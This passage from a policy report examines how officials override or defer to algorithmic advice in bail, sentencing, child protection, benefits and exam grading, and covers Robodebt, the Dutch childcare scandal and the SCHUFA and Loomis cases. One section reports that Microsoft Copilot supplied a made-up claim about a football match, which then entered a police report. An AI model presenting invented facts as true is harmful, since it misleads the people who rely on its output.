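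Part of the reason is that judges overrode the score's recommendations for young defendants. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so young defendants get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Adopting the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. Had judges followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. The overrides look like errors if the only aim of a sentence is to prevent crime, but they look correct to a judge who thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same burglary. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac add that following every recommendation would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

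Other overrides are harder to defend. In the courts where the score had the most influence, racial gaps in sentencing grew, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide effect on racial gaps, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in black defendants' sentences.

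### Randomised bail trials in Wisconsin and Utah

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran an experiment that avoided these comparison problems. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the officials who decide on bail saw the Public Safety Assessment in a random half of first hearings. The tool scores the risk that a person will miss court or be arrested again, based on their age and eight facts about their criminal history. A second formula uses the scores to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) notes that the officials also read a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the person's job and family.

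*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 24.5 per cent of cases when the judge saw it and in 30.1 per cent when the judge did not. Showing the recommendation therefore increased agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, and most of the agreement would have occurred without it.

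Random assignment also gets around the problem that nobody knows how detained people would have behaved. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases without a score and releases 750 people, of whom 600 return to court and 150 do not. In another 1,000 cases she sees a score and again releases 750, but now 630 return and 120 do not. Call the number in each thousand who would return if released *N*. It is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups, because chance formed them. The judge makes an error when she releases someone who fails to return or holds someone who would have returned, so

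errors without the score = 150 + (*N* − 600)

errors with the score = 120 + (*N* − 630)

The score has prevented 60 errors, whatever *N* is.

In Dane County, the same calculation showed no significant change in errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the tool would have done worse than the judge if it had made every decision alone, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

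The final results, reported in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), confirmed that the tool made little difference to outcomes. Officials did shift towards the advice. For people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, they granted signature bonds in 45 per cent of cases when they saw the tool and 58 per cent when they did not. But across all scores, new criminal activity before the case ended was almost equally common with the tool (28 per cent of cases) and without it (27 per cent). Missed court dates, days in jail and racial gaps did not change either.

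Griffin and colleagues suspect that in Dane County the tool was poor at telling risky people from safe ones and bail did little to change behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of arrested people would misbehave on one type of bail but not on another. If so, even a perfect score could not have helped much. The weakness of the early analyses is that they cover few decision-makers. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that the original analysis covers a single judge.

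The pattern of overrides was very different in a similar trial in four Utah counties, where judges made the first bail decision from a paper file, with no hearing and no defence lawyer. Figures for 9,855 cases in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) imply that judges went against the recommendation in about 52 per cent of cases when they saw it. Without seeing it, they would have disagreed with it in about 58 per cent. These counts cannot show which overrides were mistakes, because nobody observed how the people who had to post cash would have behaved if they had been released without that requirement.

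### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. If the risk that a child will end up in foster care scores 18 or more, the screen marks the call as a "mandatory" investigation, and workers need a supervisor's approval to close the call.

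For some time, a software fault fed wrong information into the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the score each worker saw in that period with the one the model should have produced, an experiment no agency could ethically have set up on purpose.

Workers investigated 66 per cent of all calls marked mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those marked mandatory by mistake. They were better at catching risks when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. Social workers who visited the investigated families offered services to more than half of those in the first group and 15 per cent of those in the second.

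This is the best field evidence that officials can correct a faulty score, but it does not show that they noticed the faults. The workers could still look up the family's records, including the facts that the software got wrong, so they could have produced the same pattern by reading the records and mostly ignoring the score. They did not ignore it altogether, because the share of calls warranting a mandatory flag that they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent after the tool arrived. The study's main weakness is that its standard for judging workers' decisions is largely the model's own corrected score, which can also be wrong about a child.

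Two randomised trials have since measured outcomes for children. Grimon and Mills report in *Better Together?* (2025) that child injuries fell by 29 per cent when workers had access to an algorithm, and that child-protection surveillance of black children also fell. The workers achieved this by choosing children at greater risk of harm whatever the algorithm predicted, and by paying closer attention to other information it brought to their notice, rather than by following its scores. The algorithm alone did worse than workers and algorithm together, but that comparison rests on a simulation. Serious injuries are rare, so the size of the fall in injuries is probably uncertain.

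In Northampton County, supervisors saw risk scores for a random share of 4,752 referrals over 14 months. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports that showing supervisors the scores led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, little change for the others, and fewer later reports of maltreatment. It found no evidence that racial gaps widened. The fall in later reports is encouraging but ambiguous, because a child in foster care may attract fewer reports whether or not the placement was right.

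These results are better than those for bail, possibly because child-protection workers have more useful options. Services can change how a family lives, whereas bail in Dane County seems to have changed hardly anyone's behaviour.

### Job centres, police stations and benefit claims

The lowest override rates come from Poland and Spain. In 2014 Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A computer calculated the profile from interview answers, and the clerk could change it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks changed the profile in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Nobody established how many of the profiles were wrong. Clerks who disliked a result could also have gone back and entered different answers, which would not count as an override.

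Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer another attack. The risk level determines how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the level the system calculates but cannot lower it. In 2022 the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported that officers kept the calculated level about 95 per cent of the time. Eticas worked from outside the police and could not check individual files to see whether officers should have raised the level more often.

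Interviews with officials give a different impression. Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, asked frontline staff how they used algorithmic tools. Most blended the advice with their own judgment, which Snow calls "artificing". Ignoring the tool was the next most common response, and deference was rare. Snow found that how staff used a tool depended partly on whether they understood it and could modify it. But few professionals are likely to tell an interviewer that they defer to a tool, and some may do so without realising it.

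A trial in Colorado instead recorded how staff used drafts written by a language model. Before deciding an unemployment claim, staff often have to send follow-up questions to the worker or the employer. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built a model that drafts these questions. Eight staff members worked through old claims with the model in some weeks and without it in others. They sent the model's draft unchanged 22 per cent of the time and discarded it entirely 1 per cent of the time.

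Reviewers who did not know the origin of each draft clearly preferred the edited versions to the model's unedited ones, so the staff's edits improved the drafts. But the reviewers rated questions written with the model no higher on average than questions the staff wrote alone. The model did not save time either, as the average difference of four seconds was not statistically significant. All eight participants still called the model useful, so the agency would have concluded that it worked if it had relied on a satisfaction survey.

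The trial's conditions were unusually favourable to careful editing. Managers helped choose the participants, who had no backlog and, even without the model, wrote better questions than the agency had originally sent. The model was also small, because claimants' data could not leave the agency's systems. A new employee with 40 open claims and a more fluent model might send many more drafts unchanged.

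### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose two benefits offices each receive 1,000 recommendations from the same software, 100 of which are wrong. Staff in each office override 100 recommendations.

| Office | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 70 of 100 | 30 of 900 | 60 |
| South | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 180 |

Both offices override 10 per cent of recommendations, and each would have made 100 wrong decisions if it had followed them all. North's staff improve on the software, while South's overrides are no more accurate than if staff had picked the files at random. Even North could be treating people unjustly, if most of its 30 mistaken overrides took benefits away from members of one ethnic minority.

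To tell these offices apart, an agency needs to know which recommendations were wrong. Allegheny County found out by accident, but other agencies could ask experienced staff to review a random sample of files without seeing the score or the original decision, much as the Colorado reviewers did. Later outcomes also help, provided the agency treats the outcomes as unknown for people it detained and families it never visited.

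Interpreting an override rate also requires knowing what officials would have decided without the advice. Utah's judges overrode about half of the recommendations, yet seeing the advice still moved them towards it. Conversely, a low override rate doesn't prove deference, because a clerk and a computer that apply the same simple rule will agree on nearly every file. Agencies can measure the advice's influence by hiding the score in a random share of cases or by asking staff to decide before they see it.

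A statewide override rate does not reveal prejudice, which researchers can detect only by splitting the overrides by group and by direction. Albright did this for Kentucky in earlier work described by De-Arteaga and colleagues, and found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for white ones at low and moderate risk. The statewide rate also hides differences between counties. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, so black defendants would have gained less from the reform even if each judge had treated everyone alike.

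An override can also be right when the score is accurate. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score predicts what will happen if the court does not intervene, but a judge needs to know whether intervening would help. They divide defendants into four groups: those who would commit no crime with or without cash bail, those who would commit one either way, those whom cash bail would stop from committing one, and those whom it would provoke into committing one. Someone in the second group gets a high score, but demanding cash from them prevents nothing, so a judge who overrides the score for that person has not misjudged the risk.

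### Workload, justification and blame

The rates in these studies differ enormously, partly because they count different things.

| Setting | What counts as an override | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Changing the profile | Under 1% |
| Spanish police | Changing the risk level (only upwards) | About 5% |
| Dane County bail | Deciding against the recommendation | 24.5% |
| Allegheny hotline | Closing a call marked mandatory | 34% |
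| Virginia sentencing | Refusing a recommended diversion | Over 50% |
| Utah bail | Deciding against the recommendation | About 52% |

In Poland, heavy workloads probably discouraged overrides, because clerks had little time for each person and accepting the computer's profile was the quickest way to finish an interview. In Allegheny County, workload gave staff a reason to override. The county investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after it introduced the tool, apparently because it had no capacity for more. A worker who accepted every mandatory flag would have had to close other worrying calls without investigating them. So whether a busy office follows advice will tend to depend on whether the advice saves work or adds to it.

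How supervisors respond to overrides may matter more than whether staff have to justify them. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged call and still closed a third of them. Polish clerks had to give a reason for changing a profile and almost never changed one. Panoptykon reported that the clerks feared trouble with their superiors, whereas a hotline supervisor who regularly approves requests makes overriding a normal part of the job. None of these studies compared different rules within the same office, so the comparison is only suggestive.

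Fear of blame affects which advice officials reject. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for them, as judges, than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. Utah's judges behaved as if they felt the same way, overriding about 72 per cent of recommendations to release and about 16 per cent of recommendations against release.

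But in Dane County, the judge overrode 11 per cent of recommendations for a signature bond and 48 per cent of those for cash bail. Judges in Wisconsin can presumably be blamed for their decisions too, so local habits must also matter. Part of the difference may be that a defence lawyer could speak at the hearing in Dane County, while Utah's judges had only a file with the police officer's account.

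A score can also reduce blame. Virginia let judges impose longer sentences on sex offenders with high scores but gave them no matching reason to shorten sentences for those with low scores. Sex offenders' sentences still fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient, which is close to Albright's explanation for Kentucky. If they are right, an official may follow advice she doesn't believe because it gives her an excuse. The advice would displace her judgment only if she could not risk deciding without that excuse. A judge who already wanted to be lenient has more freedom to do so with the score.

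### Green's argument against human oversight rules

Many laws allow an agency to use an algorithm on condition that a person makes the final decision. Ben Green, who ran the online bail and loan experiments with Yiling Chen, attacks this approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for some form of human oversight. His argument is roughly this:

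1. The rules assume that officials can spot an algorithm's mistakes and correct them.
2. The evidence suggests that people mostly cannot do this reliably. They defer to bad advice and override good advice.
3. So oversight rules provide little protection.
4. But they make a faulty or controversial algorithm look safe enough to use, and they shift responsibility for its failures from the agency and the developer to the official at the desk.

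Green wants to shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for that decision at all, and show by experiment that its staff can oversee the algorithm as proposed. The public, or a body accountable to it, should then be able to review the agency's case and reject it. Green does not conclude that agencies should let the software decide alone.

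Poland fits his argument well. The government could describe the tool as advice because clerks could change a profile, although they hardly ever did. Dane County partly fits it. The judge overrode a quarter of the recommendations, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that seeing the tool made the judge better at choosing when to override it.

The best reply to Green comes from Allegheny County. When a software failure there understated some families' risk, workers still investigated many of them, whereas an automatic system would have passed them over. Any agency's software may fail in a way that nobody tested for, and a person who can overrule it is useful when that happens, even if she adds little most of the time. A family can also question her, and a court can hold her to account. The child-injury trial strengthens the reply, because workers and the algorithm together did better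 than the algorithm would have done alone.

This is a good reason to keep the right to override, but it does not defeat Green's fourth step. A law that treats the official's signature as sufficient protection would permit the Polish job centres' use of scores as readily as the Allegheny hotline's. De-Arteaga and colleagues credit Allegheny's success partly to conditions that no such law guarantees. Workers could see the original records, and they had learned to screen calls before the score existed. As these workers retire, their replacements may never have decided a case without the score, so an agency that passed Green's test at first could later fail it.

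His proposal is also slow if it requires a full trial every time. Dane County began its experiment in 2017 and received the final report in January 2024. A smaller agency could start with something quicker, such as yearly reliance drills.

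## Findings of public inquiries and courts

A reliance drill shows whether staff would catch a wrong score, but not whether anyone would listen to them. Public inquiries are the best source of evidence on whether warnings are heard, because they can make officials testify and hand over their emails. According to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the royal commission into Australia's Robodebt scheme heard 115 witnesses and received over 958,000 documents from the government. These records show that people often spotted the problem early, some before the system had done any harm.

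### Robodebt and the averaged income

From July 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services used tax records to look for people who had received too much in benefits. The benefits depended on what someone earned in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for the year. The department filled the gap with *income averaging*:

assumed fortnightly income = yearly income / 26

Suppose a casual worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no earnings. The formula averages her $26,000 annual income to $1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights when she had no work. If the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, an income of $1,000 would entitle her to only $50. She therefore appears to owe $450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850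 in total, when she actually owes nothing.

She could disprove the debt by finding her payslips, but the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year and many people no longer had theirs. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out that the assumption of steady earnings was especially unrealistic for students, because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

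According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people before stopping in November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that income averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

Government lawyers had similarly advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow debts based on averaging alone. The 2015 cabinet proposal nevertheless stated that no change in the law was needed. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, as he recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. In August 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was unlawful, but the department that commissioned it never asked for a final version.

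Claimants who appealed often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous decisions against income averaging at the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. But that tier's decisions were not published and were not binding in other cases. The department could accept a loss, cancel that person's debt and keep sending the same letters to everyone else. Appealing would have risked a public ruling. The Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but officials misled the investigators about the legal position. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) notes that the commission also criticised the Ombudsman's office.

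Claimants could see what was wrong with Robodebt by redoing the sum on a calculator, without access to secret code, so Danaher's worry about algorithms that no human can follow does not apply. They understood the formula but had no practical way to make the government stop using it. Bill Browne argues in The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* that people decided on Robodebt and automated data-matching made it possible. Staff who had to check each case by hand could hardly have raised so many false debts.

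### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and pay part of the cost themselves. For years the tax authorities demanded the entire benefit back from parents who could not prove they had paid their full share. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €300 might have to repay all of it.

From 2013, a risk-selection model helped to choose which applications to check. It was trained on earlier files, gave each application a score between 0 and 1, and passed those with the highest scores to an official. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International, the officials who checked these files received no explanation for the high scores.

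The government first estimated that the scandal had affected about 26,000 parents, and has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. The model did not select all of them, as investigators also targeted whole childminding agencies and treated every parent on an agency's books as a suspect. The model helped determine which families were checked. Because the all-or-nothing rule turned small gaps in their paperwork into ruinous debts, even a perfectly fair model would have exposed some honest families to that harm.

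In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo advising that the authority had acted unlawfully towards one large group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it, and the memo became public only in 2020. The national ombudsman recommended compensation for much the same group in August 2017. Parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had blacked out, which made it hard to find out what they were accused of.

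Going to court rarely helped the parents either. The Dutch Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. For years, Dutch rulings helped the tax authorities in other cases too, whereas the Australian tribunal had agreed with many claimants but its decisions had no effect on other cases. The parents' lawyers, reporters and a few members of parliament, including Pieter Omtzigt, a sceptic of models, eventually forced the matter into the open. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee described "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month.

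### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the government cancelled exams and told Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, to keep grades in line with earlier years. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual's algorithm then predicted how many of each grade a school would get, mainly from the school's results in the previous three years and its pupils' earlier attainment, and assigned the grades to pupils in rank order.

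In a chemistry class of 20 at a school where nobody had won an A* in three years, the algorithm might predict two As and no A*. The best student would then get an A, even if her teacher was certain that she deserved an A*, because the teacher's opinion affected only her place in the ranking. In classes of five or fewer, Ofqual used the teachers' grades instead, because a few past results are a poor basis for a prediction. Private schools had more of these small classes. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives.

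Experts had tried to examine the model in advance. In April the Royal Statistical Society offered Ofqual two of its members as advisers. Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement that would have limited for years what they could say about the model, so the society refused. In July the House of Commons Education Committee asked Ofqual to publish the model immediately so that others could check it. Ofqual published the details on 13 August, the day students got their A-level results, too late for anyone to suggest changes.

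The algorithm had lowered about 39 per cent of the A-level grades teachers had proposed, or some 280,000 results. Students protested outside the Department for Education, and on 17 August the government let them have their teachers' grades if these were higher. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, later told MPs that the fundamental mistake had been to believe the public would ever accept the method.

This challenge succeeded in four days, whereas Robodebt lasted more than four years. The students all got their results on the same morning and could often compare them with what their teachers had expected. Schools and parents supported them, and universities were about to give their places away. People received Robodebt letters individually and might believe that they had made a mistake.

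Under teachers' grades, the share of A-level grades at A or above rose to about 38 per cent, from about 25 per cent the year before. Students were unlikely to have improved that much, so their victory did not show that teachers' grades were more accurate. Ofqual had a real problem to solve. But the government had chosen to prevent grade inflation even if that was unfair to some individuals, and hardly anyone outside government had a chance to debate that choice before students lost university places because of it.

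### A football match that never took place

Birmingham City Council was formally responsible for deciding whether fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv could attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November 2025. The council acts on the recommendations of a safety advisory group, which hears from the police and others. West Midlands Police at first planned for the fans to come. The force changed its mind after a video call with Dutch police about disorder at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam a year earlier, to which 2,800 Israeli fans had travelled. On 16 October the advisory group advised Villa to give Maccabi no tickets.

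The group's chair had asked the police for a clearer rationale on 9 October. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the reply a day later contained questionable claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search. After a public outcry over the ban, the group met again on 24 October to reconsider, and the police supplied a longer written report. The chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, lists eight inaccuracies in that report, including these:

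| Police report of 24 October | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave a figure of 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by opponents |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

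The claim about the West Ham match came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. It entered the evidence eight days after the ban, so it cannot have caused the ban, but it may have helped to keep it in place. AI's influence on the original decision is harder to judge. The police did not repeat the false claims of 10 October when they briefed the group on 16 October, but Cooke assumes that their commanders had those claims in mind when they recommended the ban.

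Many of the errors probably had nothing to do with AI. The figure of 5,000 officers, for example, may come from a remark by the Dutch police about a match in Paris. The errors about Amsterdam tended to exaggerate the disorder and the Maccabi fans' part in it, and Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected the police's case. This is very close to selective adherence. Someone would probably have checked a search result that made the fans look peaceful.

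The force had ways to catch such errors but did not use them. Some of the material bypassed its intelligence unit, and the officer who had spoken to the Dutch police had thrown away his handwritten notes. A representative of the Community Security Trust, which works to protect British Jews, warned the police that a ban would feel like an attack on the Jewish community. He also told them that he did not speak for Jews in Birmingham, yet the police consulted local Jewish representatives only after recommending the ban. The committee's chair, Karen Bradley, told MPs that Aston Villa was happy to host the visitors (Hansard, *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, 2026). She also suggested that someone could simply have rung London's Metropolitan Police to ask how the West Ham match had gone, which nobody had done.

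The advisory group was supposed to test the police's case, but its members were reluctant to second-guess specialists. In Cooke's view, the force argued so strongly that the group had little or no option but to accept. The police's advice therefore displaced the group's judgment. Copilot played a smaller part, but once the police had included its made-up claim in a report, readers had no reason to suspect that the claim came from a chatbot.

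Even the chief constable, Craig Guildford, did not know that AI was the source. He told MPs in December 2025 and January 2026 that it was not, and then had to write to correct himself. In August 2026 the police conduct watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member, but it has not yet decided whether any of them has a case to answer. The inspectorate's final report, described in Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), recommends that members of such groups declare when they have used AI and have a person verify its output.

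### When a score counts as a decision: SCHUFA

Robodebt's victims knew that the government had decided against them, but when a company produces a score and someone else acts on it, each can say that the other is responsible. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case.

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. After a lender turned down a woman known as OQ, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. The company told her the score and described its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, decided whether to lend.

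Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The court named three conditions for it to apply:

1. There is a decision.
2. The decision is based solely on automated processing.
3. It has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, so the dispute was mainly about whether a score counts as a decision. The judges held that it does when a lender "draws strongly" on it, so that the score plays a determining role in whether the person gets credit. They relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the applicant's score is low.

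The judges' main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law. If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank would have to but couldn't, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. OQ could then have been left without an explanation from either.

A score that counts as a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. The judges left the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

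The ruling comes closer than any other discussed here to treating displacement as a legal wrong, because it depends on how lenders use a score, not on who formally decides. It should matter to public agencies too, since the regulation also covers most of their work. Polish clerks who changed fewer than 1 in 100 computer-generated profiles would be an obvious test case. But as Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the judges took the German court's description of the lenders' behaviour as given. They did not say how strongly an official has to draw on a score for the ruling to apply, or how a claimant could prove it. A low override rate would be useful evidence but not enough on its own.

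Article 22 also protects only individuals. It would not apply to a budget forecast or an epidemic model, however completely ministers deferred to it.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on what explanation people can expect of an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The judges held that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If a company claims that the details are trade secrets, it has to show them to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against those of the person affected. This ruling would make SCHUFA's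 refusal to OQ harder to defend.

### A secret score with warnings: State v. Loomis

American courts have approached secret scores differently. In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. He scored high on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. Loomis received six years in prison followed by five of supervision.

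In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's three objections to the use of a risk score at his sentencing: the developer kept the score's weights secret, the score described a group and not him, and it took account of his sex. On secrecy, the court reasoned that he could check the report's 21 questions and answers about his criminal record and argue that the score was wrong. That would let him catch a clerk's mistake, such as an arrest that never happened, but not show that the tool gives too much weight to arrests.

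The justices did set limits. A judge may not use the score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge also has to give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must warn that:

- the developer keeps the weights secret
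- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
- nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin's population
- it was not designed for sentencing.

Loomis's own case gives reason to doubt that warnings are enough. His report already included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence. The prosecutor still told the judge that they were a factor in choosing the right sentence, and the judge mentioned them when ruling out probation.

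At a later hearing the judge said the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without the score, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that he had given the score little or no weight. He may well have been right, since Loomis had a long record. But he said so after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and participants in Green and Chen's experiments did not seem to notice that a score had changed how much weight they gave to risk. If the judge had written down a provisional sentence before reading the score, the justices would have had better evidence than his own account.

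To assess a score's influence, the European court in the SCHUFA case looked at how lenders usually respond to a low score, while the American court in Loomis looked at one judge's stated reasons. The European approach is better at detecting deference across an office, because a person who follows a score can always give additional reasons for doing so. The American approach allows for the possibility that a particular judge decided independently even if his colleagues did not.

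### Systems that nobody investigates

Governments set up inquiries after something has gone badly wrong, so these cases are weak evidence of how often such systems work. The Covid-19 Inquiry has the same limitation. An inquiry can also make ignored warnings look like a more reliable sign of trouble than they are.

Suppose 200 agencies use a score, 10 of them fail badly, and inquiries find that all 10 had ignored a warning. Suppose also that 150 of the other 190 had ignored a warning that turned out to be mistaken or unimportant. Then only 10 of the 160 agencies that ignored a warning, or about 6 per cent, failed badly. Because the inquiries would not examine the other 150, a reader of their reports might conclude that ignoring a warning nearly always leads to disaster.

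Court cases are selective in another way, because someone has to know that a score was used and have the time and money to object. Loomis saw his score in a report, and OQ asked for hers. People may never suspect that a score has wrongly placed them at the back of a queue. To estimate how often these systems fail, researchers would have to check a random sample from a full list of the systems in use. Public registers are meant to supply that list.

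## Surveys and disclosures on AI advice in government

A public register can list the software that an agency uses, but not what a minister typed into a chatbot. Britain's register covers tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public", according to a written answer to MPs reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). It lists Redbox, a chatbot that the government built for its officials. In summer 2025, Marsh reports, Redbox had over 6,000 users who sent about 30,000 messages a week, or roughly five each. Those figures do not show whether officials used it to fix typos or to choose between two pension plans. To find out, researchers have to ask officials or obtain the few records that governments release.

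### Surveys of American officials

Penta Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that 27 per cent said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025. About as many said the same of experts and of web searches. Six in ten used AI at least once a day. The most common uses were background research on policies and issues (42 per cent), writing and editing (40 per cent) and brainstorming (34 per cent).

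At least 15 per cent of the respondents therefore research policy with AI but do not say it informs their perspective. Some of them may only look up dates and bill numbers. Others may underestimate its influence, as participants in Green and Chen's loans experiment seem to have done when a risk score made them more cautious. The 27 per cent includes only officials who notice an influence and admit it, so the true share could well be higher. The figure also doesn't measure how strong the influence is, because someone whose view AI "informs" may still reject most of what it suggests.

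With a random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, so a ten-point rise would be unlikely to be due to chance. But Axios does not explain how Penta recruited its respondents. If the 2026 sample contained more young staff than the 2025 one, the share could have risen without anyone changing their habits.

Other surveys show how much the results depend on who answers. Smart Cities Dive reports that Gallup found 21 per cent of American public-sector employees, many of whom never work on policy, using AI daily or several times a week in late 2025. Agility PR Solutions' *2026 media habits report* (2026) puts daily use at 96 per cent among "policy insiders" in Washington, a label that may include people outside government. Penta's figure of six in ten is probably the most relevant to public decisions because Penta surveyed people who make policy or work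 closely with those who do.

Penta also found that 69 per cent of Republican policymakers used AI daily, compared with 57 per cent of Democrats. Only 5 per cent of Republicans did not use it at all in their daily work, compared with 13 per cent of Democrats. Any slant in the chatbots' answers would therefore reach a larger share of Republican policymakers than of Democratic ones.

### What legislators and their staff ask for

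In summer 2026 the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman, filed an amendment to the annual defence bill. The first line of the amendment's summary was garbled and ended in "Claude responded:" because a staffer had pasted a chatbot's answer, including its time stamp, into the public record. He had broken no rule, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), and Luna said that most staff use such tools.

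Summarising an amendment is more like clerical work than advice, but other uses of AI in Congress are closer to advice. Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about public health insurance on long drives, and compares it to an expert who may not be completely right. While working on a housing bill that has since passed, Representative Mike Flood asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying family homes. One subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. This may be the most important example, because members of Congress are supposed to question experts on the public's behalf.

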